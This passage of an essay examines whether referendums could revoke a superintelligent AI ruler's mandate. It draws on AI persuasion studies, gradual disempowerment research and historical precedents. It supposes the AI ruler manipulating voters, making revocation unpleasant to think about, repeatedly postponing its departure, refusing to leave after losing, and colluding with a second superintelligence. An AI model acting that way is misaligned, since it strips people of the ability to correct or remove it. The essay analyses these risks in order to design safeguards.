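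Speed explains much of the AI's advantage. It normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, and a conversation with it contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, about 51 words every 92 seconds, the number of claims fell to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

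Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of the third had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

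The two studies agree that one open conversation can change many minds. They differ on what this means for politics, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through one. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The 2026 midterms support him. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign texted using AI replied. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, and Democrats beat their polls by around four points in key races.

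This is reassuring about today's campaigns but much less so about a ruling superintelligence. It would not need to win people's attention, because they would already be asking it about their health, their taxes and perhaps their children's schooling. Tadepalli's argument leaves out an AI that controls a platform and could manipulate its recommendations, and a superintelligent ruler would be in at least as strong a position. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts several subtler methods as persuasion, including making a topic unpleasant to think about. A ruler could use that method to prevent a revocation movement without ever winning an argument against it.

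### What they imply about years of argument

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. The effect of a single conversation therefore fades well within the four years that separate the two votes in Ackerman's plan.

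The weeks before each vote are more dangerous. If the ruler talked openly with one voter in five just before polling day, and each conversation had the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, the total would move by about four points, enough to turn a 53 percent majority for revocation into a defeat. If the effect then faded as Hackenburg and colleagues found, little more than half a point would remain ten months later, but the vote would already have been decided.

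Neither study shows what happens when persuasion continues for years. Over four years, covert argument that added one point every eight weeks would move opinion by 26 points if none of the effect faded, but by only about one point if each gain faded quickly. The experiment is compatible with both outcomes, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

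The participants also heard only one persuader. Ackerman's third stage depends on opponents who answer back, and in a real campaign each side would cancel some of the other's effect. But voters may not argue much with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, because they assumed its opinions were fixed and saw little point in trying to persuade it. If people took their doubts about revocation to the ruler instead of to their neighbors, years of discussion might produce far fewer of the counterarguments Ackerman counts on.

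Others besides the ruler would have persuasive AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behavior, such as signing petitions. A government that wanted its old powers back could use such AI to gather the signatures for the first stage.

### What would replace the threat

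Andrew Johnson stopped obstructing Reconstruction when the Senate could remove him, and the justices of 1937 faced a plan to add enough new justices to outvote them. Such threats can be useful even when a ruler sincerely tries to fulfill its mandate, because any mandate is unclear in places, and an official who can lose her job has a reason to read the unclear parts as her overseers do.

Ordinary people have usually had a deeper source of power than the ability to remove officials, because their rulers needed them. In August 1980 Polish shipyard workers went on strike, and a communist government that could not run the yards without them agreed to let them form an independent union. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that much of the influence usually credited to elections comes from this dependence. States have needed their citizens' labor, taxes and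 military service, and even collecting taxes depends on most people paying without resistance. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to represent its citizens. Nobody would have to seize power for this to happen. Each employer or ministry that replaced people with cheaper machines would weaken citizens' position a little more, and once machines ran the farms, factories and police, a general strike would put little pressure on the ruler.

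People could keep the means to shut the system down, but the threat to do so is credible only if they could manage without it, and voters who depended on the system for insulin would hesitate. They could build a second AI to restrain the first, but then they would need a way to revoke the second one's authority, and two superintelligences might agree with each other more easily than with the voters.

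The periodic reauthorization in Rost's model looks more promising, because the ruler's power would lapse unless people renewed it. From 1689 the English Parliament authorized military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted an effective army had to keep returning to Parliament. A charter could strengthen the threat of expiry by leaving human officials with the keys and passwords to police systems and power stations, but those officials would also have to be able to run them when the ruler's authority expired.

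People could lose that ability while keeping the formal right to revoke. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, which could happen while they remained numerous and prosperous. A revocation clause gives them a realistic way only if people can keep the voter rolls, print the ballots, investigate complaints and draft a workable plan for the handover. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative scenario set around 2049, describes a world that still holds elections but whose representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how many small, reasonable delegations could add up until people had lost the ability to set goals as well as to achieve them.

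The evidence that relying on AI has begun to erode people's abilities is limited, and it concerns individuals more than institutions. In four Polish clinics, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22 percent afterward. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that the models were undermining users' judgment, and found that the potential for this appeared to be growing. Neither result shows that a country could lose the ability to run an election. But skills do fade without use, and decades under a competent ruler would give them a long time to fade.

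The obvious remedy is regular practice in running votes. Swiss voters decide national questions up to four times a year, so their officials never have to relearn how to run a vote. A charter could reserve some real decisions for human votes, run by human staff, even where the ruler would decide better. Some of these decisions would be worse than the ruler's, and each of those would give someone a reason to hand the remaining decisions to the ruler too.

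### A verdict the ruler can always postpone

Ackerman treats the later agreement of old opponents as the final sign that a constitutional change was real, which is why his critics call his account winner's history. In a revocation, the old opponent is the ruler, so if its agreement were part of the proof, its resistance would count as evidence that the question was still open.

Rulers have judged before whether the people they govern are ready to govern themselves. After the First World War the League of Nations put former German colonies under the supervision of other countries, on the ground that their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves." It assigned South West Africa to South Africa. In 1966 the United Nations General Assembly declared that arrangement over, but South Africa stayed. In 1971 South Africa offered the International Court of Justice a plebiscite to find out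 which government the inhabitants wanted. The judges declined the offer and held that South Africa had no right to be there. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

A sincere ruler could postpone its departure just as long for better reasons. It might say that 53 percent was too narrow a majority, that support had dipped since a good harvest, or that many who voted the first time had since died. Each request for one more vote would sound reasonable. But a movement with steady 53 percent support, which wins any given vote 84 percent of the time in the earlier example, wins five in a row only 42 percent of the time and ten in a row only 17 percent. A ruler that kept asking would eventually see the movement lose, and could sincerely conclude that it had been right to wait.

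A limit on the number of votes would prevent this only if the charter also limited the arguments about whether each vote counted. Courts usually require litigants to raise all their objections at once, so that they can't keep adding new ones. The charter could likewise require the ruler to publish all its objections within, say, three months of the first vote. If the certifiers had not reached a decision by a fixed date after the last vote, the result would stand. Such a rule would sometimes shut out an important discovery, so a human body might have the power to grant one extension of a few months, but it should not be able to grant a second.

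### The case for using the test anyway

A public test makes it much harder for a ruler to hide that the people have rejected him. Chile's 1980 constitution required a plebiscite on whether General Pinochet should rule for another eight years. When Chileans voted in October 1988, the opposition collected the results from polling places and ran its own count. "No" won by 56 percent to 44. That night, before the government admitted defeat, the air force commander, a member of the ruling junta, told reporters that "No" had won. Pinochet gave up the presidency in 1990. Without a public date, question and count, he could have gone on claiming that most Chileans supported him.

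Pinochet needed his generals, but a superintelligence might not need anyone, so a publicly visible result might not force it to leave. If it stayed, everyone would still learn at the same moment that it had stopped honoring its mandate. Without such a result, people would have to guess this from arguments about what the mandate meant. A number fixed in advance would also help an honest ruler, by leaving less room for self-deception about when it had to obey.

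The persuasion experiments also suggest how a benevolent ruler could limit its part in the debate. Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little by itself. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people the chatbot's actual instructions to persuade them reduced its effect on all sixty policy issues tested. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 participants, that it also helped to warn people that someone might have prompted a chatbot to persuade them.

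Requiring accuracy is another possible limit. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories and found that those arguing against them were not consistently more persuasive. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs it had produced.

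The researchers tested models far less capable than a superintelligence, which might persuade more people with fifty true words than a debater could with a thousand. A stricter rule would therefore be safer: the ruler would give only published reasons and public answers, the same for everyone, and decline to discuss revocation in private, at least in the months before a vote. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Publishing the ruler's whole case would at least let its opponents inspect the reasons.

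The charter could also treat passing the test as sufficient but not necessary proof of settled judgment. The ruler would have to leave if a demand for revocation passed, but could not claim that humanity had chosen to keep it if the demand failed. The invented example of panic and settled demand shows why passing and failing deserve different weight. Suppose half of all demands for revocation are settled and half are panics, and each kind passes as often as it did in that example.

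| Votes required | Settled demands that pass | Panics that pass | Chance that a demand is settled if it passes | Chance that a demand is settled if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 71% | 13% | 85% | 25% |
| Three | 60% | 2% | 97% | 29% |

A third vote makes success almost conclusive evidence that a demand is settled, but it makes failure slightly less informative, because more settled demands now fail. The ruler's influence widens this difference if it favors keeping the ruler in power. A movement that wins anyway has passed a harder test than the one assumed in the table, while one that loses may have lost because of the ruler's advantages. This reasoning is weaker if governments seeking their old powers have persuasive AI of their own, because some victories would then be suspect too.

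If the test is not necessary, the charter needs other ways to end the ruler's authority. The ruler might be free to step down on weaker evidence, such as a single vote of 80 percent, or people might refuse to renew its authority when it next expired. People could also use these easier routes in a panic, so they suit only withdrawals that a later vote could reverse.
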